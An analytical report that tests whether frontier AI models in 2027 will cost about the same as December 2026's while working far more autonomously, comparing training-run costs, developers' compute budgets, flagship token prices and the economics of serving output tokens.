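# Whether frontier AI models in 2027 will cost about the same as today's while being far more autonomous

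## What the forecast says and what would count as the same cost

Frontier AI models are the few most capable general-purpose AI systems on sale at a given date. In December 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both came out in November and can write software, analyse data and draft documents. Their autonomy is the length of the tasks they can finish without human help.

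The forecast is that frontier models in 2027 will cost about as much to train or run as those of December 2026, while doing far longer pieces of work on their own. It combines claims that people in the industry have argued separately, and it has no single author.

The forecast is wrong if the models of 2027 work alone for weeks but each job costs thirty times as much, or if prices stay where they are and the models still get stuck on the same jobs. Both claims must also hold for the same model, so a cheap model alongside a separate, expensive and very autonomous one would not count. Somebody who gives the cost claim a 70% chance and the autonomy claim 80% must give both together a chance between 50% and 70%. That chance is 56% if the claims are independent, and it should be lower if longer autonomy tends to come from heavier spending.

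### Training and running a model

Developers pay for some of a model's autonomy during training, before anyone uses it. A model is a very large set of numbers that a computer combines with an input to produce an output, and training is the computation that sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the computer adjusts them until the model predicts a huge body of text well. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credits the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, to large-scale pretraining and to reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks. An OpenAI researcher also called GPT-6 Astra the company's largest training run.

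Running a model to produce output for a user is called inference. Providers publish list prices per million tokens, charging more for the output a model writes than for the input it reads. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* list the same rates for the two baseline models, $8 for input and $40 for output.

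A developer pays once to train a model and again each time someone uses it. If a training run costs $1 billion and customers use a thousand trillion tokens, training adds $1 to the cost of each million tokens. If customers use three times as many tokens, the developer can spend $3 billion on the next run and training still adds only $1 per million. Training costs can therefore rise steeply for years without raising the price of a token, as long as use grows just as fast.

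"Training cost" here means the energy for the final training run plus the share of the hardware's working life that the run uses up. It excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shows that such exclusions can make a large difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had put the training of one model at about $6 million. Amodei pointed to reports that the company had 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion, and concluded that its total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories. He could not confirm the chip count, but in any case the $6 million covers only one model's training, not the company's total spending.

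### Four measures of cost

"Cost" in the forecast could mean four things: training cost, the price of a token, cost per task, or hourly cost. Cost per task is what a buyer pays for all the tokens a model uses in one attempt at a job, and buyers will usually care more about it than about training cost or token price. Hourly cost, the price of an hour of human-equivalent work, is the cost per task divided by the hours a skilled human would need for the same job.

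Price per token, cost per job and cost per human hour of work can diverge quickly. Suppose a December 2026 model is priced at a flat $10 per million tokens. It uses two million tokens on a job that would take a skilled person five hours, so the job costs $20, or $4 per human hour. Its successor is priced at half as much per token, but the developer now gives it jobs that would take a person forty hours, and each uses sixteen million tokens. Each job then costs $80, or $2 per human hour.

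| Measure (invented figures) | December 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $1 billion | $3 billion | 3 times |
| Million tokens | $10 | $5 | half |
| Task | $20 | $80 | 4 times |
| Hour of human-equivalent work | $4 | $2 | half |

The token price has halved, but the task takes eight times as many tokens, so it costs four times as much. A firm comparing the model with a salaried employee sees the hourly cost fall by half, while a firm with a fixed budget per job sees its bill quadruple. The example assumes that tokens rise in proportion to the length of the job, which understates the cost if a model has to reread a growing record of its own work.

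The baseline models already show a gap of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same list prices for input and output, yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra beat Fable by 5.5 points on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI was comparing its own model with a competitor's, and the conditions were uneven. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Fable ran at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at "xhigh", and that Fable's score covered 113 tasks against Astra's 122. Still, a twentyfold difference between models with the same input and output rates must come mostly from how many tokens they use and how many of those qualify for a discount, which buyers can tell almost nothing about from the list price.

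Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in September that token pricing "doesn't make any sense" and that buyers want a price per task, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. By August, OpenAI had reportedly begun letting some large customers pay only for completed tasks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Joins Salesforce, Others In Testing Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, which cites the news site The Information.

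Cost per task is probably the hardest test for the forecast to pass, because longer work generally takes more tokens. Hourly cost is the easiest, because it divides by human hours, which grow with the task. Anyone defending the forecast should name the measure in advance, since one of the four will nearly always look flat.

### How close is close enough

"About as much" also needs a number. People often call it "the same order of magnitude", which can mean within a factor of about 3.2 in either direction (the square root of ten, or half an order of magnitude) or, more loosely, within a factor of ten. For today's output price of $40, the strict range is about $13 to $126 and the loose range is $4 to $400.

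The loose band is too wide to be very informative about prices. Even the strict band is wide enough to include a tripled bill, which a customer would hardly call unchanged. But it does separate products that people in the market treat as different. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model for everyday work, lists at a quarter of Astra's price and so falls outside the strict band.

Whether training costs count as the same can depend on the tolerance. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, shows training costs growing 3.5 times a year. After twelve months at that rate, costs would be just outside the strict band but well inside the loose one. A model released in June 2027, after six months of the same growth, would cost about 1.9 times as much as today's and fall within both. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects costs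 growing around threefold a year. One year of such growth would fall narrowly within the strict band, even though the forecast is clearly not one of stable costs.

So a pass on the strict tolerance means that costs are no more than about triple the baseline, but it doesn't show whether they are level or climbing. The baseline is fixed at Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, and the comparison covers models on sale during 2027. If the baseline moved forward with each new release, almost any gradual rise would look like no change.

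### The argument for the forecast

The case for expecting both halves at once rests on four premises:

1. A given capability gets cheaper each year. (See *The price of a fixed capability, and the capability a fixed price buys*.)
2. Developers spend that gain on stronger models instead of charging less. (See *What a token costs and what could move the price in 2027*.)
3. What buyers and investors will pay keeps the total in a band. (See *What it costs to train a frontier model*.)
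4. Longer autonomous work does not need spending that grows faster than the gain. (See *Whether longer autonomy has been bought with heavier spending*.)

Amodei illustrates the mechanism with a hypothetical case in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. Now suppose that better methods and chips make every dollar go four times as far. A developer who still spends $10 million gets a model that used to cost $40 million, which solves about 52% of the tasks instead of 40%. Sam Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, described the same relationship in the essay *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

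Altman said that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example was a drop of about 150 times in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is far steeper than his rule. Amodei, looking at nearly the same period, noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks 15 months later at about a tenth of the price, which is a fall of a little over six times a year. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about four times a year, up from a 2020 estimate of 1.68 that counted only better algorithms. These figures are rules of thumb, and both men run companies that benefit from the belief that AI is getting cheap.

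The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts a much slower fall in cost. It expects that running a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. Spread evenly, a 90% fall over five years is a factor of about 1.6 a year. The two claims are compatible because Gartner holds the model's size fixed while Altman holds its ability fixed, and much of the saving he describes could come from smaller models learning to do what only large ones could do before.

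Amodei wrote that savings in training "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models" because a more intelligent system is worth so much. Prices at the top of the market have often been consistent with this. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, points out that OpenAI's first frontier reasoning model launched at $60 per million tokens, the same as GPT-3 in 2021, even though the price of models matching GPT-3 had by then fallen to six cents. But developers do pass some of the savings on to customers. The Indian Express, in *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*, reported that OpenAI halved prices in its cheaper tiers in September and said it was passing on its savings. The two baseline models are listed at 20% less than their predecessors. A cut of that size is well within the strict tolerance, so it does not count against the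 forecast.

Altman and Amodei do not support the forecast's premise that spending will stay within a band. Altman sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". Amodei expected the cost of a frontier model to keep rising until AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, which he thought would take at least tens of billions of dollars and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He argued that efficiency gains do not reduce what a laboratory spends, but he did not claim that spending holds steady. OpenAI likewise describes a cycle in which wider adoption supports more investment, which improves both intelligence and efficiency.

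There is better evidence for a limit set by buyers. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, on what American businesses pay. The effective price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September, and the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45%. The top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. The data cover only a few months and one platform's customers, and part of the fall in price must come from firms switching to cheaper models. Still, the figures suggest that buyers resist high prices, and that this pressure affects token and task prices much more directly than training budgets, which investors can keep funding for some time.

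The forecast also depends on the premise about autonomy. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* in a year, last year's capability now costs 1/*g* as much. If the added autonomy would have raised the cost by a factor of *r* without that gain, spending changes by a factor of *r*/*g*. With Amodei's guess of *g* = 4 for training, the cost stays within the strict tolerance as long as *r* is below about 13. The limit is about 32 with Altman's *g* = 10 for use, and about 5 with the old estimate of 1.68. If a year's progress in autonomy takes five times the resources, the forecast passes the strict test at the two higher rates and is borderline at 1.68. If it takes fifty times the resources, the forecast fails at all three.

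## What it costs to train a frontier model

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost them, so most figures are outsiders' estimates based on the amount of computing involved. Estimators calculate the number of arithmetic operations in the run, usually from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Then they work out how many hours of chip time those operations need and multiply by a price per hour.

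Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, give the conversion:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The speed is in operations per second, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. For pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chip, which peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs from $120 million to $560 million, a nearly fivefold range even when the operation count is known exactly.

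A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value during a training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts that loss as part of the run's cost. It assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips arrive, so using a new $1 billion cluster for three months costs between $70 million and $80 million. It then adds the cost of electricity, which depends on the chip-hours, the power each chip draws, the data centre's cooling overhead and the price of power.

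By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Pricing training runs at cloud rental rates gives figures about twice as high on average, and AI 2027's compute forecast uses an estimate of about $100 million for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues think a single estimate is accurate only to within a factor of three to four, or five for models trained on Google's own chips. That is about as wide as the strict tolerance of 3.2, so comparing an estimate for a 2026 model with one for a 2027 model could easily fail to show whether the cost had stayed the same. Growth rates are more reliable, because an error that affects every model by the same factor doesn't change them.

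### The trend to the end of 2027

Cottier and colleagues studied 45 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at release. They found that the cost of a final training run rose 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The estimate was 2.6 times a year using rental prices, and 2.9 when they excluded models trained on Google's chips. At 2.4 times a year, GPT-4's $40 million would grow to about $1.3 billion after four years, in line with their forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

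Hardware made up roughly half to two-thirds of the estimated full cost of developing GPT-4 and three other models, including experiments and salaries. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49%, counting their shares in the company. Energy was only 2% to 6%, so cheaper electricity would barely change the total.

Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs growing faster, at 3.5 times a year, and gives the trends behind that figure. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Together, these trends imply that the cost of a training run rises about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

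If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, they reach the strict limit after about eleven months, so a model released in September 2027 would be within the limit but one released at the very end of the year would exceed it. At the older rate of 2.4, any release in 2027 would be within the limit. A result that depends on a few weeks is not very useful, and it would be more informative to say that the trend implies costs will roughly triple.

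Chip prices could affect the cost of training more than the release date does. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If training compute grows fivefold in 2027, a run will cost 2.5 times as much if performance per dollar doubles again, and five times as much if it stays flat.

These are growth rates, and a dollar figure for the December 2026 models is much harder to get. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed how much compute its 2026 models took, and there seems to be no public estimate with a documented method. Estimates exist for older closed models, but some are inferred from benchmark scores, including the Claude 3 Opus figure in Epoch AI's list of models that used more than 10²⁵ operations. Such estimates can't be used to test this forecast, because they already assume the link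 between compute and ability that needs to be checked.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around $500 million. Eighteen months of growth at 2.4 to 3.5 times a year would bring the cost of the largest runs to between $2 billion and $3 billion by December 2026, and another twelve months would bring it to between $4 billion and $11 billion. This extrapolation is rough because it starts from a single uncertain figure, the one for Grok 4.

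### When a better model cost less to train

The fivefold trend follows the models that used the most training compute, which have not always been the best models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February, but it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue that pattern. GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

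Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had just learned to get much more out of reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most language models took around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in all later stages together. In Epoch's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training could give the same performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than competitive pressure allowed.

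Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of under 1.6 times a year, close to the rate at which chips got cheaper, so the final training run for a leading model may have cost little more in 2025 than in 2023. This is probably the best historical evidence for the forecast that frontier models in 2027 will cost about the same as today's.

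Epoch did not expect the lull to last, because it depended on reinforcement learning being a tiny part of the cost. By one estimate, developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million becomes $200 million in eight months, and after that any further tripling nearly triples the cost of the whole run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published a figure, but one of its researchers called GPT-6 Astra the company's largest training run. A new technique as good as the 2024 ones could keep training costs down again in 2027, but developers can't count on finding one.

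Reinforcement learning also makes a run more expensive per operation, because the model has to generate its attempts token by token, which uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume chip utilisation of at most 20% for this step. On their assumptions, an operation in reinforcement learning typically costs at least twice as much as one in pretraining, so counting operations alone will underestimate the cost of training as developers shift towards reinforcement learning.

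It is also getting harder to say where a training run ends, because a developer can keep training a finished model and release the result as a new one. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a model called Agent-2 is trained with 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and its successors Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add another 10²⁸. Agent-4 took half as much compute as Agent-2 if only its added training counts, but twice as much if all the earlier training is included. The total is the fairer measure, since Agent-4 could not exist without the earlier training. The cost of a 2027 model that extends a 2026 one should therefore include both stages.

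### The final run and the research around it

Before a final training run, a developer pays for smaller trial runs, synthetic data (text that models generate for other models to learn from) and models that it never releases. R&D compute is all of this plus the final run. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

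| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The error bars are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to about 12%. The percentages measure spending, so the final runs' share of the actual operations is probably higher, because experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does.

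Even so, OpenAI's ratio of about ten to one is far higher than that of Cottier and colleagues, who assumed in 2024 that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Either their evidence, which came mostly from older models, was already out of date, or research takes a larger share of compute at the frontier.

"Cost to train" should still mean the cost of the final run, because that is the only part that belongs to a single model. An R&D budget covers several models, including some that will appear years later, and any split between them would be arbitrary. But the final run's cost can be misleading by itself. OpenAI's final run was smaller for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the same thing happened in 2027, the forecast would be right about training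 cost, but it would be wrong to credit the better model to efficiency alone, because some of the cost would have moved to the research budget.

### What developers are spending in 2026

Companies' compute budgets are easier to observe than the cost of a single training run, and they are rising about as fast as the estimated cost of a run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

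Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering supports this. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a rise from about $4.4 billion to about $18.8 billion, a factor of 4.3. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of $7.3 billion for all of 2025, which implies growth by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2023.

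These totals include the cost of serving customers, but that is not the main expense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. That is almost five times the $1.2 billion of a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3 times. Anthropic does not publish the split, and the estimate combines training with Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff. That work may be growing very quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month.

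The budget also gives a rough check on the extrapolated cost of a run. If two-thirds of Anthropic's $18.8 billion went to R&D, and final runs took between 10% and 23% of that, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, then Anthropic spent between $1.2 billion and $2.9 billion on the final runs of all its models over nine months. That could cover one run of about $2 billion or several smaller ones, but $3 billion for a single run looks high. OpenAI could afford more, since it has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

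The forecast assumes that the total cost will stay within a band because buyers and investors will only pay so much. So far, their money has let the total grow. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* shows that Anthropic's compute bill fell from 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, even though the bill nearly quadrupled. Customers can resist high prices for each task and still together spend enough to fund a much larger training run.

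Anthropic has also signed contracts that commit it to spending more. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term commitments, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030. Spread over four years, that half comes to more than $110 billion a year, nearly three times the rate of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. One deal for Nvidia chips with SpaceXAI, the company that now makes Grok, costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute spending at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can leave the deal at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it is clearly not planning for flat costs.

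Money could still run short. Epoch AI estimated in June that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on reserves or borrow. But Epoch's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues, using Anthropic as its example, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

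The supply of chips looks like a firmer limit. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, while the largest training runs have grown by a factor of 5 a year. Runs can outgrow the supply only for a while, by taking a larger share of it. New construction will not help much in 2027, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Safety concerns may also delay some runs. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it put off training a powerful new model for security reasons.

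### Why efficiency gains have not lowered the bill

Algorithmic efficiency in training means getting the same capability from less compute through better model designs, data or training methods. The resulting savings are in addition to those from cheaper chips.

Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 times to about 60 times, in large part because people measure different things. An estimate that counts only pretraining improvements leaves out the tenfold saving from reinforcement learning, and one that covers the months around that change makes an unusual gain look typical. Estimates also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark, and a gain in mathematics may not carry over to writing or long office tasks.

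The estimates also differ in whose training they describe. A developer that is catching up can copy methods that others paid to discover, or train its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, extracted through more than 13 million exchanges. A developer that matches last year's best model in these ways may need only a small fraction of the original compute, but its costs don't include what the leader spent. Very high estimates of efficiency are therefore a poor guide to the cost of the next frontier model, because the leading developer can't copy from anyone ahead of it.

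By a rough calculation, a developer that keeps its training cost flat for a year would still make about 60% as much progress as one that increases its raw compute fivefold, in line with the trend. If efficiency improves fourfold in a year, as Amodei guessed, and chips provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar, the same money buys about 6 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). The developer that scales up gets 20 times as much. The 60% figure assumes that ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Altman suggests. It becomes 55% if efficiency improves threefold and 79% if it improves sixtyfold. The calculation also assumes that the efficiency gains continue, which takes experiments, so it describes a developer that freezes spending on its final training run while its research budget keeps growing.

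Developers have reinvested the savings mainly because a company competing to build the best model is unlikely to accept 60% of its rivals' progress. Better methods also spread, so a developer that used them only to cut costs would soon face competitors using the same methods at full scale. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the industry, in which compute gets cheaper but use grows faster, so total spending keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, which was first observed in the nineteenth century, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

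### How AI 2027's compute forecast has held up

AI 2027's April 2025 forecast makes specific assumptions about the leading AI company, which it models on OpenAI. Enough time has passed to compare several of these assumptions with what has happened. Computing capacity is measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Quantity | AI 2027's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's capacity in 2025 | 1 million H100s on average | OpenAI went from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million |
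| Leading company's compute spending in 2026 | $30 billion to $40 billion | OpenAI committed to about $50 billion |
| Leading company's revenue in 2026 | $45 billion | Anthropic took $33.2 billion in nine months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.4 times a year | 1.49 times a year |
| Share of compute serving customers in 2026 | 28% | At most 27% at Anthropic in the first half |
| Largest run finishing by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ operations | No documented estimate |

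The forecast was close on capacity and chips. Spending and revenue have somewhat exceeded it, since another quarter like its third would bring Anthropic's total for the year to about $50 billion. The match on serving customers may be partly luck, because OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and customers, while the forecast allotted 30% to customers.

The forecast is less reliable on the size of training runs, which it estimates by assuming they use 40% of the leading company's total compute from 2024 to 2026. According to Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's final runs used about a tenth of its R&D compute in 2024, and so an even smaller share of its total compute. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, since AI 2027's category may include runs that never led to a release. But if Denain and Wu's figures are closer to the truth, the actual runs of 2026 are probably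 much smaller than those in the scenario.

In AI 2027, the leading company's compute costs rise from $40 billion to $100 billion in 2027, but little of the increase goes into training runs. The company starts no large pretraining run that year and keeps improving the model it trained in 2026. By the last quarter, training runs fall to 20% of its compute, while research experiments rise to 35%, from 6% in 2026. The cost of the final training run would then look fairly stable even as the company's total spending more than doubled.

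The forecast also assumes that competition for chips will hold the improvement in performance per dollar to 1.2 times in 2027. There are already signs of this pressure. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that demand exceeds its available compute and that capacity it buys at short notice usually costs more per unit. With the assumed improvement, a run with five times the compute would cost about 4.2 times as much. To stay within the strict tolerance, a developer would have to limit growth in its training compute to less than about 3.8 times.

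## What a token costs and what could move the price in 2027

Training costs have multiplied since 2023, but the price of a token from the best models has not. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at launch in March 2023, and it charges $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Prices changed a lot in between and sometimes rose.

### Flagship list prices since GPT-4

| On sale from | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
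|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | $15 | $75 |
| December 2024 | o1 | $15 | $60 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $15 | $75 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
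| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $2, then $4 from December | $10, then $20 from December |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| *Cheaper tiers* | | | |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |

Prices for most of the Claude models come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and an older Anthropic list, and OpenAI publishes the rates for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the other prices are second-hand. The GPT-5 price comes from Novyny.LIVE's *How GPT-5 could ignite an AI price war*, which cites TechCrunch. The GPT-5.2 price comes from AI Model Matrix's *GPT-5.2*, and the Gemini prices come from TecAdmin (2026), a technical site that compiled November's releases.

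Every price in the table is within a factor of ten of the two baseline models' current prices, so flagship prices pass the loose test. GPT-4.5 was too expensive to pass the strict test and GPT-5 was too cheap, although OpenAI released them only six months apart.

The forecast compares prices about a year apart, so the closest precedents are December-to-December changes. OpenAI's output price fell by a factor of 4.3, from $60 for o1 to $14 for GPT-5.2, and then rose by a factor of 2.9 to $40. Anthropic's fell by a factor of 3, from $75 to $25, and then rose by a factor of 1.6. Three of these four changes were within the strict tolerance of a factor of 3.2, two of them narrowly. Both changes in OpenAI's input price were outside it.

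OpenAI raised its output prices in steps during 2026. Token Plan, a price-comparison site, lists GPT-5.4 at $15 and GPT-5.5 at $30, and GPT-6 Astra then launched at $50. Anthropic's top output price fell from $75 to $25 in November 2025, then rose again with Fable 5. In August 2025 Anthropic charged 7.5 times as much as OpenAI for output from its best model, and now the two charge the same.

Whether the frontier price rose or fell can depend on which model counts as the frontier one. Claude 3 Opus was Anthropic's most expensive model in December 2024, but the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at most things and cost $15. If Sonnet is the starting point, Anthropic's price rose in 2025 instead of falling. Tracking the Opus name doesn't resolve this, because Opus was Anthropic's top tier only until June 2026, when the company put Fable above it at twice the price. Between August 2025 and September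 2026, the price of an Opus model fell from $75 to $20, but the price of Anthropic's best model on general sale fell only to $40.

Anthropic also offered a more expensive model, Mythos Preview, only to selected customers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes the company as saying that Fable 5 cost less than half as much, so Mythos Preview must have cost more than $100 for output.

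GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as Astra, and OpenAI reports that Sol scored within half a point of Astra on a coding test. A buyer who mainly writes software could reasonably call Sol a frontier model, which would make today's frontier price $10.

### What it costs to serve a token

Most of the cost of serving a token is chip time, so the cost depends on how many tokens a chip can process in an hour. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the model's active parameters, the ones it uses for that token. In many large models, these are a small fraction of the total. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 71 billion per token, according to TecAdmin. Each active parameter takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a token needs about 142 billion operations.

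A chip can process many input tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed limits the rate. The formula for the cost of a training run therefore also applies to input tokens, with two million operations per active parameter for every million tokens.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, so any figure is a guess. Suppose a flagship model has 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, and runs at 60% utilisation on Nvidia GB300 chips, which each perform 5,000 trillion operations a second and cost $3.30 an hour. Processing a million input tokens would then take one chip about a quarter of an hour and cost about 80 cents.

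Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model writes only a few at a time. At each step, the chips read the parameters from memory again, along with a stored record of everything the model has read and written in the job so far. This reading takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers reduce the cost by batching many customers' jobs together, so the chips read the parameters once per step for all of them. But each job needs its own record, so memory limits how many jobs can run together.

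A rack of 72 GB300 chips has about 21 trillion bytes of memory, and at one byte per parameter the hypothetical model takes up nearly half of it. If the average job has a record of 500,000 tokens, which might fill 115 billion bytes, about 87 jobs fit alongside the model. At every step the rack reads each job's record, plus the job's share of the parameters, another 115 billion bytes. If the model writes three tokens per step and each chip reads 5.6 trillion bytes a second in practice, a million output tokens take 3.8 chip-hours and cost about $12.50. That is 16 times the cost of a million input tokens, whereas the two baseline models' output price is only five times their input price.

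The cost of output depends heavily on the length of the job. If records were a tenth as long, ten times as many jobs would fit in memory, and each output token would cost roughly a tenth as much. Anthropic nevertheless charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. Some developers charge higher rates for longer inputs. xAI's Grok 4.7 doubles in price once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens, according to a price table in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026), and GPT-5.5 has higher rates in sessions with more than 272,000 input tokens, according to Token Plan. If models take on much longer jobs in 2027, as forecast, each token will cost more to serve on the same chips, and more developers may start charging for length.

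Faster output also costs more, because the provider has to run smaller batches. Anthropic charges twice the normal rate for a version of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast, and it halves its prices for work that can wait. Before the November cut, OpenAI charged between $25 and $300 for a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra, depending on the level of service.

Caching lowers the price of text that the model has already processed. When a new step in a job begins with such text, the provider can reuse the stored record and skip nearly all the arithmetic. Cached text therefore costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models and a fortieth, or $0.20 per million tokens, on Fable 5.2. The buyer pays 1.25 or 2 times the input price when the text is first stored, depending on how long the provider keeps it.

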